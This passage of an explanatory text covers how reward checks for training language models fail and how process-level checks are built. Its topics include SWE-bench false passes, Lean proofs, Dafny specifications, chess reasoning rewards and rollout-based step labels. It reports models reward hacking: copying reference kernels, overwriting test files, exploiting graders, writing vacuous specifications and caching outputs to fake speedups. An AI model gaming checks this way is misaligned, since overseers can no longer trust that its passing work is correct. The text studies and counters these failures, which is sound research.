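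Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) made an earlier, lower estimate in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* They found that 7.8% of passing patches from three agents failed tests that the projects' developers had already written but that SWE-bench did not run. After also examining patches that behaved differently from the developers' own fixes, they estimated that about 11% of passing patches were wrong. The two studies used different agents and different extra tests, so the later, higher estimate does not show that agents have become worse.

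Both studies report the share of passes that are wrong, not the false-pass rate, which is the share of wrong work that passes. The figures from Yu and colleagues allow a rough estimate of that rate. Thirty agents each attempted 500 tasks, for a total of 15,000 attempts, of which 11,041 passed and 3,959 failed. If every failed attempt was wrong, adding the 2,184 wrong passes gives 6,143 wrong attempts, of which the original tests accepted 36%. Most passes were still correct because these agents were usually right.

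A model in training often has a much higher error rate, and then even a far better check can reward many wrong attempts. Suppose that 5% of attempts are right and always pass, and that only 4% of wrong attempts pass. Out of 1,000 attempts, all 50 right ones pass, and so do 38 of the 950 wrong ones. The check rewards 88 attempts, and only about 57% of them are right. The table shows how the result changes with the model's success rate when the check stays the same.

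| Attempts that are right | Right attempts that pass, per 1,000 | Wrong attempts that pass, per 1,000 | Share of passes that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 40 | 20% |
| 5% | 50 | 38 | 57% |
| 20% | 200 | 32 | 86% |
| 50% | 500 | 20 | 96% |

### Random errors and errors a model can learn

It may seem that a model can't learn much when 43% of its rewards are undeserved. If the errors are random, it can. A right attempt earns an average reward of 1 minus the false-fail rate, and a wrong attempt earns an average equal to the false-pass rate, so the gap between them is

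J = 1 − false-fail rate − false-pass rate

In the example where 5% of attempts are right, J is 0.96, close to the value of 1 for a perfect check. A wrong attempt earns an average reward of 0.04, less than the overall average of 0.088, so training still makes wrong attempts less probable on balance.

Gupta and Joshi collect experiments in which researchers deliberately reversed some of the rewards. With the rewards on 40% of the training questions reversed, the small open model Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a set of competition problems, compared with 75.9% after clean training. But Llama-3.1-8B, a model of similar size, collapsed when 30% were reversed. In a different experiment, reversing the rewards of 10% of individual attempts lowered scores by 3 to 4.7 points. The evidence is also narrow, since of the 46 surveyed studies that train a model, 44 use one from the Qwen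 family.

Suppose that the 38 wrong attempts that pass share a feature, and that any attempt with it passes. These attempts get a reward of 1, just as the 50 right attempts do, so training makes both kinds more probable. Attempts with the feature can even replace genuine attempts to solve the problem, because they always get the reward, while a genuine attempt gets it only if the answer is right.

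*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tested this with deliberately faulty checks. When the word "python" triggered a false pass, accuracy after training was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a clean check, according to Gupta and Joshi's summary of the results. When the trigger was opening with "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. When the "python" trigger worked only 80% of the time, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely. At 50%, the model did not exploit the trigger and learned almost normally. This makes sense because a model that can solve most of the problems earns more reward by solving them than by using a trick that works half the time.

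Models can learn to avoid false fails too. When a checker rejected answers in English, one model began to answer in Chinese.

Models do not always learn to exploit gaps in a test suite. Gupta and Joshi describe a code-training experiment in which weak tests raised the training reward by about eight points without affecting accuracy on separate, stronger tests. The false passes did not become more common over 800 training steps, apparently because the model had no way to target the gaps.

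### Reward hacking of tests

A model that learns to produce false passes is reward hacking. In coding tasks, it may return stored outputs instead of computing them, call the program it was supposed to replace, or alter the files that determine whether it passes.

Training models to write GPU kernels has produced well-documented cases of wrong checks. The model receives a reference program in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, and must write a kernel that gives the same outputs, preferably faster. Baronio and colleagues found that small models often copied the reference program into their answers or wrapped it in error-handling code, so the outputs matched because the reference program had produced them.

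They explain this with the advantage calculation. If the model cannot yet write a working kernel, copied kernels may be the only attempts that earn a reward. The researchers sampled 16 attempts per task, so a single copied kernel in an otherwise failing group would receive an advantage of √15, about +3.87. A stronger starting model made this less likely because some of its genuine attempts also earned rewards. But on tasks that called for combining several operations in one kernel, it took a subtler shortcut by combining the simple ones and leaving the computationally heavy one to PyTorch.

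In *TritonRL*, Woo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how much such shortcuts can inflate scores. They graded kernels by whether their outputs matched the reference on five random inputs, then graded them again with added checks that the kernels did the actual work. A model counted as solving a task if at least one of ten attempts succeeded. AutoTriton, a model that another group trained with reinforcement learning, solved 87% of single-operation tasks under the looser grading and 57% under the stricter grading. On tasks that combine operations, its score fell from 94% to 1%.

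Training is only part of the explanation, because DeepSeek-R1, a general model, fell from 79% to 14% on the same combined tasks. But AutoTriton and another specialised model wrote more kernels that avoided the real work than their base models did, which suggests that training without strict checks made the problem worse.

How often current models hack tests depends on the model and the opportunity, so nobody has a general figure. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 13 frontier models on tasks where scripts graded an agent's use of tools. The models exploited the graders at rates from 0% to 22.3%. In a training experiment where models could overwrite the test software, two of eight learned to cheat. The researchers also trained six models beforehand on sample solutions, of which only 1.2% contained hacks. Two of the six began hacking within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Cheating can also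 affect published rankings. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis had dropped SWE-Bench Pro after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

### Hidden tests, generated tests and stricter rules

Keeping the tests where the model cannot read or edit them prevents it from copying the expected outputs. It doesn't make the tests more thorough, so over thousands of attempts training can still find wrong programs that pass. Hiding the tests also makes unstated requirements harder to meet. In the type-hint task, a model that could read the tests would have used the name `get_annotation`.

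Generated tests can fill some of the gaps. Yu and colleagues used a language model to write tests in two stages. The first stage targeted lines of code that the correct fix affected but the existing tests didn't run. In the second, the model wrote mutants, which are plausible but wrong versions of the correct fix, and added a test whenever a mutant passed all the existing ones. The number of tasks where the tests rejected at least one previously passing patch rose from 198 after the first stage to 251 after both. But in 53 of the 500 tasks, the new tests were too strict and required details of the developers' fix, so the researchers had to correct them. The method also needs a correct fix to start from, which a new problem doesn't have.

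Without a correct fix, a developer can generate many test suites and keep the candidate program that passes the most. Shi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *CVeDRL*, work out how reliable the tests must be for this to select a correct program with a given confidence. When the number of independent test suites is very large, their condition approaches

p ≥ 1 / (1 + c)

Here p is the probability that a test's expected output is right, and c is the average share of the program's branches that the tests run. A branch is one of the alternative routes through a program, such as the code that runs when `n < 2` or the code that runs otherwise. If the tests reach every branch, their expected outputs need to be right only about half the time. If they reach half the branches, the expected outputs need to be right about two-thirds of the time, and adding more suites with the same coverage can't lower that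 threshold. Real test suites from one model are also unlikely to be independent, since a model that misreads a problem once may well misread it again.

Tests that reach the branches handling unusual inputs are hard to write. When Shi and colleagues trained a small model to write tests and rewarded it in proportion to coverage, it mostly tested ordinary inputs and neglected boundary cases. To correct this, they made the reward rise more steeply as coverage approached 100%.

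Stricter rules block particular shortcuts. Baronio and colleagues gave zero reward to any kernel that used PyTorch's built-in operations. Woo and colleagues combined such rules with a model judge that reads the code, and trained their own model under both. On single-operation tasks, the model scored 81% under looser grading and 78% under stricter grading, so few of its passing solutions relied on the blocked shortcuts. On combined tasks, which were left out of its reinforcement learning, it scored 77% under the looser grading and 23% under the stricter. A version trained with a different teacher model scored 30% and 23% on those tasks, which shows that the size of the gap depends on more than the rules. Rules also cover only the shortcuts that someone has noticed, and a model judge adds errors of its own.

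Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that tested defences against exploitable false passes during training, each on one task or a few models. Occasional use of a trusted check may not be enough. In experiments with deliberately faulty checks, runs that would otherwise have plateaued were only delayed when a trusted check was used at every tenth training step. Preventing a complete collapse required the trusted check at every second step, and even then the model kept producing the trigger for false passes.

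## Can a program check each step and not only the result?

A program can check a step that meets three conditions. The program must be able to identify where the step begins and what it relies on, the step must be in a form the program can read, and it must be true or false regardless of how the work ends. The error in Ana's problem, 20 − 12 = 6, meets all three conditions, and a calculator could detect it without the next line. The claim that "there are 2 days in a day" fails the second condition because it is in ordinary English. A plan such as "try small cases first" fails the third because nobody can call it right or wrong before seeing where it leads.

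Formal proofs meet the conditions by design. Researchers have made other kinds of work meet them by changing what the model writes.

### Checking every move of a formal proof

Suppose we know that a = b and that b = c, and want to prove in Lean that c = a. If the two assumptions are called h₁ and h₂, three tactics are enough (the text after the dashes is a comment):

```
symm        -- swaps the sides: the goal is now a = c
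rw [h₁]     -- replaces a with b: the goal is now b = c
exact h₂    -- h₂ is exactly this, so the proof is complete
```

Lean works out the new goal after each line. If the third line were `exact h₁`, Lean would reject it, because h₁ proves a = b and the goal is b = c. The error message would point to that line, and the first two lines would still be valid.

Lean checks only whether a step is legal. The `symm` tactic swaps the two sides of an equation, so using it twice restores the original goal, but Lean would accept a hundred uses in a row.

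*Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* deals with this by making the best score depend on finishing the proof. It trained provers on the verdicts for single tactics as well as whole proofs. Every tactic in a completed proof gets a reward of 1. In a failed proof, the tactics before the first error get one lower score and everything from the error onwards gets another. Uesato and colleagues' annotators similarly counted every step after a major mistake as wrong. The method subtracts the average outcome reward for the problem from each tactic's score, and adds the result to the usual advantage at the tactic's first token. With this training, STP-Lean, a prover with 7 billion parameters, improved from 56.7% to 59.2% on a set of competition problems with 64 attempts at each. On a second set, ProofNet, the paper reports no gain with 64 attempts and a gain from 17.2%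 to 18.6% with 32.

Checking of this kind works at a scale that human grading cannot approach. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Anthropic's model Claude. A day later, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes a separate check in which all 175,187 files compiled, the theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, and a second, independently written kernel found no errors in 1,484,729 definitions and theorems. Programs had verified the proof well before people could follow it; Rubinstein's guide for human readers was 265 pages long by 22 November and still a working draft.

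The kernel is also a program, so it can have bugs. A bug could cause a false pass by letting a false proof through, and a model in training could learn to exploit it. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, reports that AI agents have become very good at finding such flaws. Lean's developers responded by shipping four additional checkers. One of them, con-leche, comes with a formal proof that its checking method is consistent if set theory is. In *Riemann con leche*, which describes building con-leche, Breitner (2026) reports not yet having seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being explicitly asked to.

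### Does the formal statement say what people meant?

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people still have to confirm that the statement is the one they intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post for readers of such announcements, gives an attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem:

for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3 then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

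Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. People would notice this mistake quickly because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that made the theorem easier than intended would be more dangerous, since the proof might well succeed.

The Riemann hypothesis was a favourable case because its statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, and number theorists had vetted it. Two independent tools then confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly that statement. Mathlib has over 100,000 definitions (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*), but it does not cover everything. A recent formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib, according to Xena.

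The company Axiom has proved the classification of finite simple groups in Lean, but the formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions that an AI wrote. One blogger had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all of them carefully. The best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it, presumably because a wrong definition of one of the groups would probably have made the theorem false.

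Sometimes the formal code covers a different theorem. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers, and 290 of the results came with Lean code. According to Xena, in around 38 of these the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed it did, but a reader who saw only that the code compiled could easily assume so.

The same gap exists when people prove things about programs. There, the formal statement is a specification of the allowed inputs and the required properties of the output. Suppose the specification for a sorting function requires only that the output be in ascending order. A function that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and every step of the proof is valid, but whoever wrote it forgot to require that the output contain the same items as the input.

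A model in training can find omissions in a specification, just as it can find gaps in a test suite. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* trained models to write programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. The average verified reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but some of the increase came from programs that satisfied weak specifications without solving the problem. With weakly specified tasks removed, a longer form of training that let the model revise its work raised the pass rate from 9.7% to 31.1%. Both the tasks and the method changed, so the difference between 58.1% and 31.1% does not measure how much of the first result came from exploiting weak specifications.

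One remedy is to test the specification itself. A specification often makes a claim about infinitely many cases, so a computer cannot check them one by one. In *AuXSpec*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) therefore pair each description of a correct output with a version that Lean can execute, and separately prove that the two agree. They then run the executable version on examples, including wrong outputs that it should reject. Testing the input [2, 1] with an empty output would expose the bad sorting specification. After training that included rewards from these tests, a model with 27 billion parameters wrote an acceptable specification within four attempts for 84.3% of problems, up from 14.3%.

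Experts reviewed 300 of the specified problems that had passed the tests and a panel of model judges, and found errors in 21. In nine cases, the two versions of the specification agreed because both contained the same misreading of the problem. A proof that they agree cannot reveal this, so Wang and colleagues had to compare them with the original description.

### Steps inside a running program

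Tests can rarely judge half a function, but a finished program passes through a series of intermediate states as it runs, and a computer can record each of them. Take these three lines:

```
total = 0
for n in [3, 4]:
    total = total + n
```

After the first pass through the loop, `total` is 3, it is an integer, and the program goes back to the `for` line. Tang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *ExecVerify*, turned facts like these into questions for a model. They ran each program, recorded every line it executed and the value and type of each variable, and asked the model to predict some of these as well as the final output. The reward is

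R = 2 × [(1 − α) × final output + α × intermediate accuracy]

where the final output counts as 1 if the prediction is right and 0 otherwise, and the intermediate accuracy is the share of up to ten questions that the model answered correctly. The researchers set α to 0.5, which makes R the sum of the two scores. A model that predicts the output and seven of ten intermediate facts gets 1.7. If it gets the same seven but the wrong output, it receives 0.7 instead of nothing.

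They compared this with training only on predicting inputs and outputs, after the same kind of warm-up on worked examples. The average score on tests of reasoning about code was 80.8 with the intermediate questions and 76.3 without. Most of the gain was in the skills the questions trained directly. Accuracy in predicting the path through a program rose from 51.4% to 73.0%, while accuracy in predicting final outputs on CRUXEval, another test, rose only from 83.5% to 85.6%. Accuracy in working backwards from an output to a possible input fell slightly. Tang and colleagues then trained both models to write code, using ordinary unit tests. The model trained on the intermediate questions averaged 57.1 across several coding tests, compared with 54.9 for the other.

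However, these are the computer's steps. The reward shows whether the model can follow a program but does not directly grade the reasoning it uses to write one.

Larger pieces of software can have tests at each stage of construction. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) presents 69 tasks, each with 5 to 15 successive stages. In one task, an agent writes an interpreter for version 5.1 of the programming language Lua, then upgrades it one version at a time to 5.5. Each stage starts with the agent's code from the previous one and has its own tests and a reward of 1 or 0. Most of the tests also check that earlier features still work.

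The Lua task shows why the third condition needs care. Lua 5.3 changes the results of some calculations, so behaviour that was correct at one stage is wrong at a later one. The tests at each stage can still clearly separate correct behaviour from incorrect behaviour because they follow that version's specification. With only a description of version 5.5, the developers would have had no clear standard for judging a half-built interpreter.

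Whole tasks are difficult even for agents that pass many individual stages. An agent with an 80% chance of passing each of eight stages would complete only 0.8⁸ ≈ 17% of tasks if the stages were independent. The best of nine models, Claude Opus 5.5, completed 18.5%, and 38 of the 69 tasks were not completed by any model. Rewarding only the final result would give a developer very little to train on, while stage rewards would distinguish an agent that failed at the first upgrade from one that failed at the last.

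Each stage is two to four hours of work, though, so the tests still grade a result and not the decisions behind it. Like any other tests, they also need protection from exploits. While looking for weaknesses, Zeng and colleagues found that an agent could make one cryptographic function appear 194 times faster by storing outputs for repeated inputs, whereas the reference solution was 38 times faster. The researchers now change the inputs on every timed call.

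### Checking the claims in a written explanation

Reasoning in English is harder for a program to read. In *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) first taught a model to write its reasoning in a fixed format, then rewarded it based on the claims in that reasoning. They call the method verifiable process supervision (VPS) and tried it mainly on chess.

First, the researchers generated 10,000 explanations from positions that Stockfish, a strong chess engine, had already analysed. Each explanation uses set phrases to consider three candidate moves. It describes any capture, check or forced checkmate, gives a likely continuation, estimates the advantage in pawns and the chance of winning, and ends by choosing a move. The researchers then trained the model to imitate these explanations. At this stage the model learned mostly how to lay out an analysis, and it found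 the best move in only about a fifth of the test positions.

Reinforcement learning followed, on positions from chess puzzles. Because the phrases are always the same, simple rules can find each claim in the text. A program compares the claims with the rules of chess or with the engine's stored analysis, and the model's total reward is

R = format reward + move reward + Σₖ wₖ rₖ

where rₖ is the score for one type of claim and wₖ is its weight. Some claims are simply right or wrong, such as whether a move gives check. Estimates earn partial credit. A claimed chance of winning gets full marks if it is within 0.1 percentage points of the engine's figure, and nothing if it is more than 10 points away. If the engine gives 87% and the model writes 82%, the score is

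1 − (5 − 0.1) / (10 − 0.1) ≈ 0.51

The weights shift during training towards whatever the model does worst. The model soon learned to recognise checks, and within 20 training steps the weight for that skill had fallen from one-seventh to the minimum of 0.05. The weight for predicting the continuation, the hardest part, eventually reached 0.24. Another score uses the model's own figures instead of the engine's, and is 1 if the model chooses the move to which it gave the highest chance of winning.

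The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters.

| | Format training only | Then rewarded for the move | Then rewarded for the move and the claims (VPS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of best moves found | 0.212 | 0.534 | 0.536 |
| Error in win rates (lower is better) | 0.310 | 0.452 | 0.218 |
| Match with the engine's continuation | 0.323 | 0.183 | 0.376 |
| Chosen move is the one it rated highest | 0.961 | 0.721 | 0.978 |
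| Different moves analysed per position | 2.19 | 1.65 | 3.10 |

Rewarding only the move made the model much better at choosing moves but worse at explaining them. In more than a quarter of positions, the model chose a move that it had not rated highest in its own analysis. A second model, a version of Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, did this nearly 70% of the time. Checking the claims prevented the decline in explanations and left the accuracy of the moves almost unchanged. The error in win rates includes missing estimates, which Kim and colleagues count as errors of 100 percentage points, but leaving out estimates also makes an explanation worse.

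They repeated the experiment on grade-school word problems with a much smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, checking its calculations and whether its final answer matched the conclusion of its working. Final answers were right for 44.6% of problems after format training, 76.0% after outcome-only training and 76.3% after VPS. The share of correct calculations was 63.8% before reinforcement learning, 65.8% after outcome-only training and 90.5% after VPS. The final answer matched the working 82.1% of the time before reinforcement learning, 62.1% after outcome-only training and 88.9% after VPS. Outcome-only training therefore did not harm the arithmetic, but it weakened the link between the working and the answer.

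A check on arithmetic would still pass the solution about Tyrion's masks. The chess experiment covers more of the reasoning because an engine can evaluate a position as well as check whether a move is legal, but few subjects have anything like a chess engine. A correct explanation also doesn't prove that the model chose its move for the reasons it gave. *VideoVera* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about its own checks on reasoning about videos, which assess what the model writes and not how it reached its answer.

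### What a fixed format leaves out

The chess format can express a capture or a win rate, but not the observation that Black's knight has nowhere useful to go. A model receives no reward for writing this, even when it is a good reason for a move. If the format leaves out the most important considerations, training could produce accurate explanations of minor points.

Kim and colleagues compared VPS with a model that reasoned freely and found moves equally well, and asked three model judges to rate the explanations out of five. For Qwen3-8B, the explanations averaged 3.42 with the fixed format and 2.58 without it. But the judges' instructions defined clear reasoning partly by whether it named moves, continuations and win rates, which the format requires. The comparison shows that the format did not make the model worse at chess, and is weaker evidence about whether the format left out anything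 valuable.

The restriction is easier to see in VideoVera. Ma and colleagues started with videos for which other researchers had recorded the positions of objects, the route of the camera or the times of actions. From these records, a program generates a question, the answer and an ordered list of the steps that a model should write. The reward for the steps is

2K / (N + M)

where N is the number of steps the model writes, M is the number on the list, and K is the largest number that match in the right order. If the list has four steps and the model writes all four plus two others, it gets 2 × 4 / (6 + 4) = 0.8, even if the others are true. In questions about routes, the program accepts only the recorded route, so another valid way to the same place would count as a mistake.

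Compared with training on answers alone, training with this reward raised the share of questions with a fully correct list and answer from 22.2% to 22.9%, and the share with a correct answer from 52.3% to 55.8%. Ma and colleagues needed a written format even for the outcome-only model, so these figures compare two rewards within the format and do not measure any accuracy lost to the format itself.

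A less restrictive approach lets the model write freely, without fitting every thought into a field, and checks whatever a program can recognise. In *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning*, Xu, Pei and colleagues (2026) extract items such as equations, quotations from a source and records of code that the agent ran. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one document, their model answered 60.18% correctly, compared with 57.73% for outcome-only training. However, reasoning that no rule recognises remains unchecked.

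### True steps that do not help

A step can also pass every check and contribute nothing. If the reward is the share of claims that are true, a model with one true claim and one false one gets 0.5. It can raise this to 0.9 by adding eight sums such as 2 + 2 = 4, without correcting the false claim. In chess, a model could analyse one easy move several times. Kim and colleagues count only the first analysis of each move when they evaluate explanations, because repetition would otherwise make a model look more accurate than it is. VideoVera's formula penalises padding, but it also penalises useful additions.

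Work on formal verification shows directly that models learn to collect such credit. Some researchers use staged rewards, which give a model a partial reward for code that compiles and a larger one for code that the verifier accepts. *Re:Form* (2025), for example, rewarded models first for Dafny specifications that compiled and then for ones that were consistent with a given program. The models learned to write specifications so weak that almost any program would satisfy them.

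The weakest possible specifications are `ensures true`, which places no condition on the output, and `requires false`, which allows no inputs and so can never be violated. *SpecRL* (2026) explains that training favours these empty specifications because one that passes the verifier can score higher than a serious attempt that fails. A model may therefore settle on empty specifications long before it learns to write good ones. The method gives a reward of zero to empty specifications and to any attempt that changes the original program.

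A list of forbidden specifications cannot cover every weak one. *Re:Form* also compares the model's specification with a reference, and adds a reward only if the model's version guarantees at least as much about the output and accepts at least as many inputs. This blocks a class of shortcuts, but someone must first write a good reference specification.

Ordinary reasoning rarely has a reference for how much a step should achieve. Xu and colleagues limit the resulting problem by capping the total reward for checks at 1, so an agent cannot keep increasing its reward by producing more items to check. Their rules still cannot distinguish a quotation that answers the question from one that is accurate but irrelevant. To do that, a program would have to estimate how much the step improved the chance of success, and Xu and colleagues designed their checks to work without that estimate.

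## Can step labels be worked out from final checks or written by another model?

A program that checks only final answers can still estimate how much a step helps. A model finishes the solution several times from the end of the step, and the program counts how many attempts reach the right answer. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced this method, called rollout estimation, to train a process reward model (PRM) without paying people to read the working.

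They turned the counts into labels in two ways. If N rollouts start from the end of a step,

soft label = (number that reach the right answer) / N
hard label = 1 if at least one reaches it, 0 if none does

They mostly used hard labels with eight rollouts per step, and labelled about 440,000 solutions to GSM8K and MATH problems. For Ana's problem, where the right answer is £4, the results might look like this:

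| Step | Rollouts that reach £4 | Soft label | Hard label | Label from a careful grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Four pens cost £12 | 8 of 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2. The change is 20 − 12 | 7 of 8 | 0.875 | 1 | 1 |
| 3. 20 − 12 = 6 | 1 of 8 | 0.125 | 1 | 0 |
| 4. Divide it by 2 | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5. Each child gets £3 | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Seven of the eight rollouts from step 3 continue with the wrong 6. The eighth includes the correction "Wait, 20 − 12 is 8" and reaches £4, so step 3 gets a hard label of 1 and the first error appears to be in step 4. The soft labels are more informative here because the change from one label to the next estimates a step's credit, and the biggest drop, from 0.875 to 0.125, is at step 3.

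The opposite mistake happens when a step is right but the model can't finish the solution. In the problem about Alice and Bob's coloured balls, the right answer is 1/3. Suppose the first step of a solution correctly gives 5 × 6 = 30 equally likely exchanges. If the model then counts only five favourable exchanges instead of ten in all eight rollouts, each one ends with the answer 1/6, and the correct step gets a label of 0.

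Using more rollouts makes a correct step less likely to be labelled wrong, but a wrong step more likely to be labelled correct. If a model succeeds from a correct step one time in five, eight rollouts will all fail about 17% of the time (0.8⁸), and less often with more. But if it reaches the right answer from a wrong step one time in ten, at least one rollout will succeed 34% of the time with four rollouts and 57% with eight. Wang, Li and colleagues saw this effect when they labelled 160 steps from grade-school problems by hand. The hard labels were 86% accurate with four rollouts and became less accurate with more.

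The labels are much less accurate on competition mathematics. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, found that only 61% to 67% of hard labels matched the human labels in PRM800K. They tried seven models as the completer, the model that finishes the solutions, and the largest did no better than the smallest.

### Chance of success and correctness

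A bigger completer doesn't solve the problem because rollouts measure the chance of success from a given point, which depends on the model that continues. A strong completer finishes more of the correct solutions but also repairs more of the wrong ones. But a step such as 20 − 12 = 6 is wrong whichever model continues from it. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, describe this as the difference between a PRM, which should judge the current step, and a value model, which predicts whether the attempt will succeed.

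In *SCAN*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) studied when each kind of mistake occurs, using ProcessBench, a collection of 3,400 solutions in which people have marked the first wrong step, if there is one. Rollouts placed the error too early mostly on questions the completer rarely solved. With a capable completer, they placed it too late mostly on questions the completer usually solved, as one would expect if it was repairing the errors.

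Their correction divides the soft label by the completer's success rate when it starts the question from scratch, capped at 1. If a model solves a question 40% of the time from scratch and 30% of the time after a certain step, the corrected label is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. This keeps a weak completer from making every step of a hard problem look bad. Ding and colleagues apply the corrected labels only to the steps shortly before the apparent first error and to those after it. They give earlier steps a label of 1, because rollouts tend to place an error near the right step but not exactly on it.

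### Finding the first error with fewer rollouts

Eight rollouts from each step of a ten-step solution add up to 80. But a PRM can learn from labels that stop at the first error, so Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, search for that error. They first run rollouts from the middle of a solution that has a wrong final answer. If any rollout succeeds, the first half is presumably sound and the error is in the second half. If none does, the error is probably in the first half. They then split the chosen half in the same way until one step is left.

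In their example, a quarter of the rollouts from the end of step 4 succeed, so the search moves to later steps. Half of those from step 6 succeed and none from step 7 do, so the search labels step 7 as the first error. If the solution has eight steps and each test uses eight rollouts, the search takes 24 rollouts instead of the 64 needed to test every step. For a solution with M steps and k rollouts per test, the number of rollouts falls from about k × M to about k × log₂ M, so the reduction is greater for longer solutions.

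The search depends on the tests being right. In the problem about coloured balls, a test just after the correct count of 30 exchanges would fail, so the search would move to the earlier steps and never examine the later step where the completer goes wrong. Testing every step would produce the same false label, but would also show whether rollouts from later steps succeed.

Luo and colleagues also reuse the rollouts, since each failed one is a new wrong solution with an error to find. They prefer failures that started from a point where most rollouts succeed, for much the same reason that Lightman and colleagues preferred convincing wrong answers. They collected more than 1.5 million step labels this way, without human grading.

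### Labels for lines of code

Rollouts also make it possible to use unit tests on an unfinished program, which usually can't run by itself. Dai, Wu and colleagues (2024) did this at ByteDance in *Process Supervision-Guided Policy Optimization for Code Generation*, treating each line as a step. They cut a program off after a line, had the model write up to 20 endings, and ran each completed program against the tests. The line was labelled +1 if any of the completed programs passed every test, and −1 otherwise. They used binary search here too. In a five-line program that can still be completed after line 3 but not after line 4, the first three lines are labelled +1 and the last two −1.

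These labels can look odd to a programmer. Consider the faulty `fib` function, which tests for `n < 1` when it should test for `n < 2`:

```
def fib(n):
    if n < 1:
        return n
    return fib(n-1) + fib(n-2)
```

After the third line, a model can still fix the program by adding a separate case for `n == 1`, so the first three lines get +1, including the one with the mistake. The first −1 goes to the last line, which is identical to the last line of a correct version. This isn't really a labelling error, because a program with an unusual condition is correct if a later line handles it. It may be better to label a line of code by whether the program can still be completed correctly than by whether the line itself is right.

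The labels also depend on the tests. Dai and colleagues thought wrong code was unlikely to pass several unit tests, but Yu and colleagues' results on SWE-bench Verified show this can happen often. A weak test suite makes a faulty beginning look recoverable. A suite that requires a function name not given in the problem can lead to a label of −1 for every line of a valid solution.

### Human labels, model judges and rollouts compared

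A model judge can label steps more directly by reading them, as a human grader does. It doesn't need to finish the solution, but it can overlook the same plausible mistakes as a person. *PRO-Step* (2026), which trains models to search documents and answer questions, reports that its model judge agreed with hand labels on 84% of steps in 50 attempts.

Zhang and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, trained PRMs on all three kinds of label. They tested whether each PRM could find the first error in ProcessBench solutions or recognise that there was none. Its score, called F1, is

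F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

where a is the accuracy on solutions with an error and b is the accuracy on fully correct ones. A PRM that calls everything correct has a = 0 and so scores 0. They also used each PRM for best-of-8 selection and measured how often the chosen solution had the right final answer.

| Source of step labels | Training samples | Finding the first error (average F1) | Best-of-8 accuracy (%) |
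|---|---|---|---|
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9 |
| Model judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9 |
| Majority vote, no PRM | none | n/a | 66.2 |

Human labels worked best for finding errors, despite having fewer than a third as many samples. The judge labels and rollout labels covered the same solutions, so the gap between their results comes from the labels. The comparison with human labels is less controlled because PRM800K contains different solutions, all to MATH problems.

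Results varied widely with problem difficulty, which the averages don't show. On grade-school problems, the PRM trained on rollout labels did best, with an F1 of 74.0 against 68.2 for the one trained on human labels. On Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems, it scored 19.8 against 44.3. It found the first error in only 12% of the faulty solutions there and rejected nearly half of the correct ones. A PRM would be expected to reject correct work if its training labels came from a completer that often failed from correct steps. Wang, Li and colleagues had measured their 86% accuracy on grade-school steps, the easiest case for the method.

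### Why best-of-8 reverses the order

Best-of-8 selection is scored only on final answers, so a PRM gets no credit for rejecting bad reasoning that reaches the correct answer. Suppose one of eight solutions to the problem about Tyrion's masks is the one that says "there are 2 days in a day" but still gets the correct answer, 12. A PRM that misses the error may choose this solution and be marked right, while one that detects it will give the solution a low score and may choose a tidier one with a wrong answer.

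PRMs trained on rollouts often miss flawed steps in solutions that reach the right answer. Zhang and colleagues tested PRMs on ProcessBench solutions of this kind. A PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's data located the flaw 3.8% of the time on average, compared with 38.2% for one trained on human labels. They also checked a sample of right-answer solutions by hand and found that flawed working was more common on harder problems, so a strict PRM will mark down more right-answer solutions on those problems.

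Rollout labels also match what best-of-8 measures. Nothing is left to continue after the last step, so its label records only whether the final answer is right, and the PRM learns to act partly as an outcome reward model. In several public PRMs, including Math-Shepherd's, the lowest score in a solution fell on the final step more than 40% of the time. The lowest score has the most influence on whether a solution is chosen, so selection by these PRMs often depended on the final answer.

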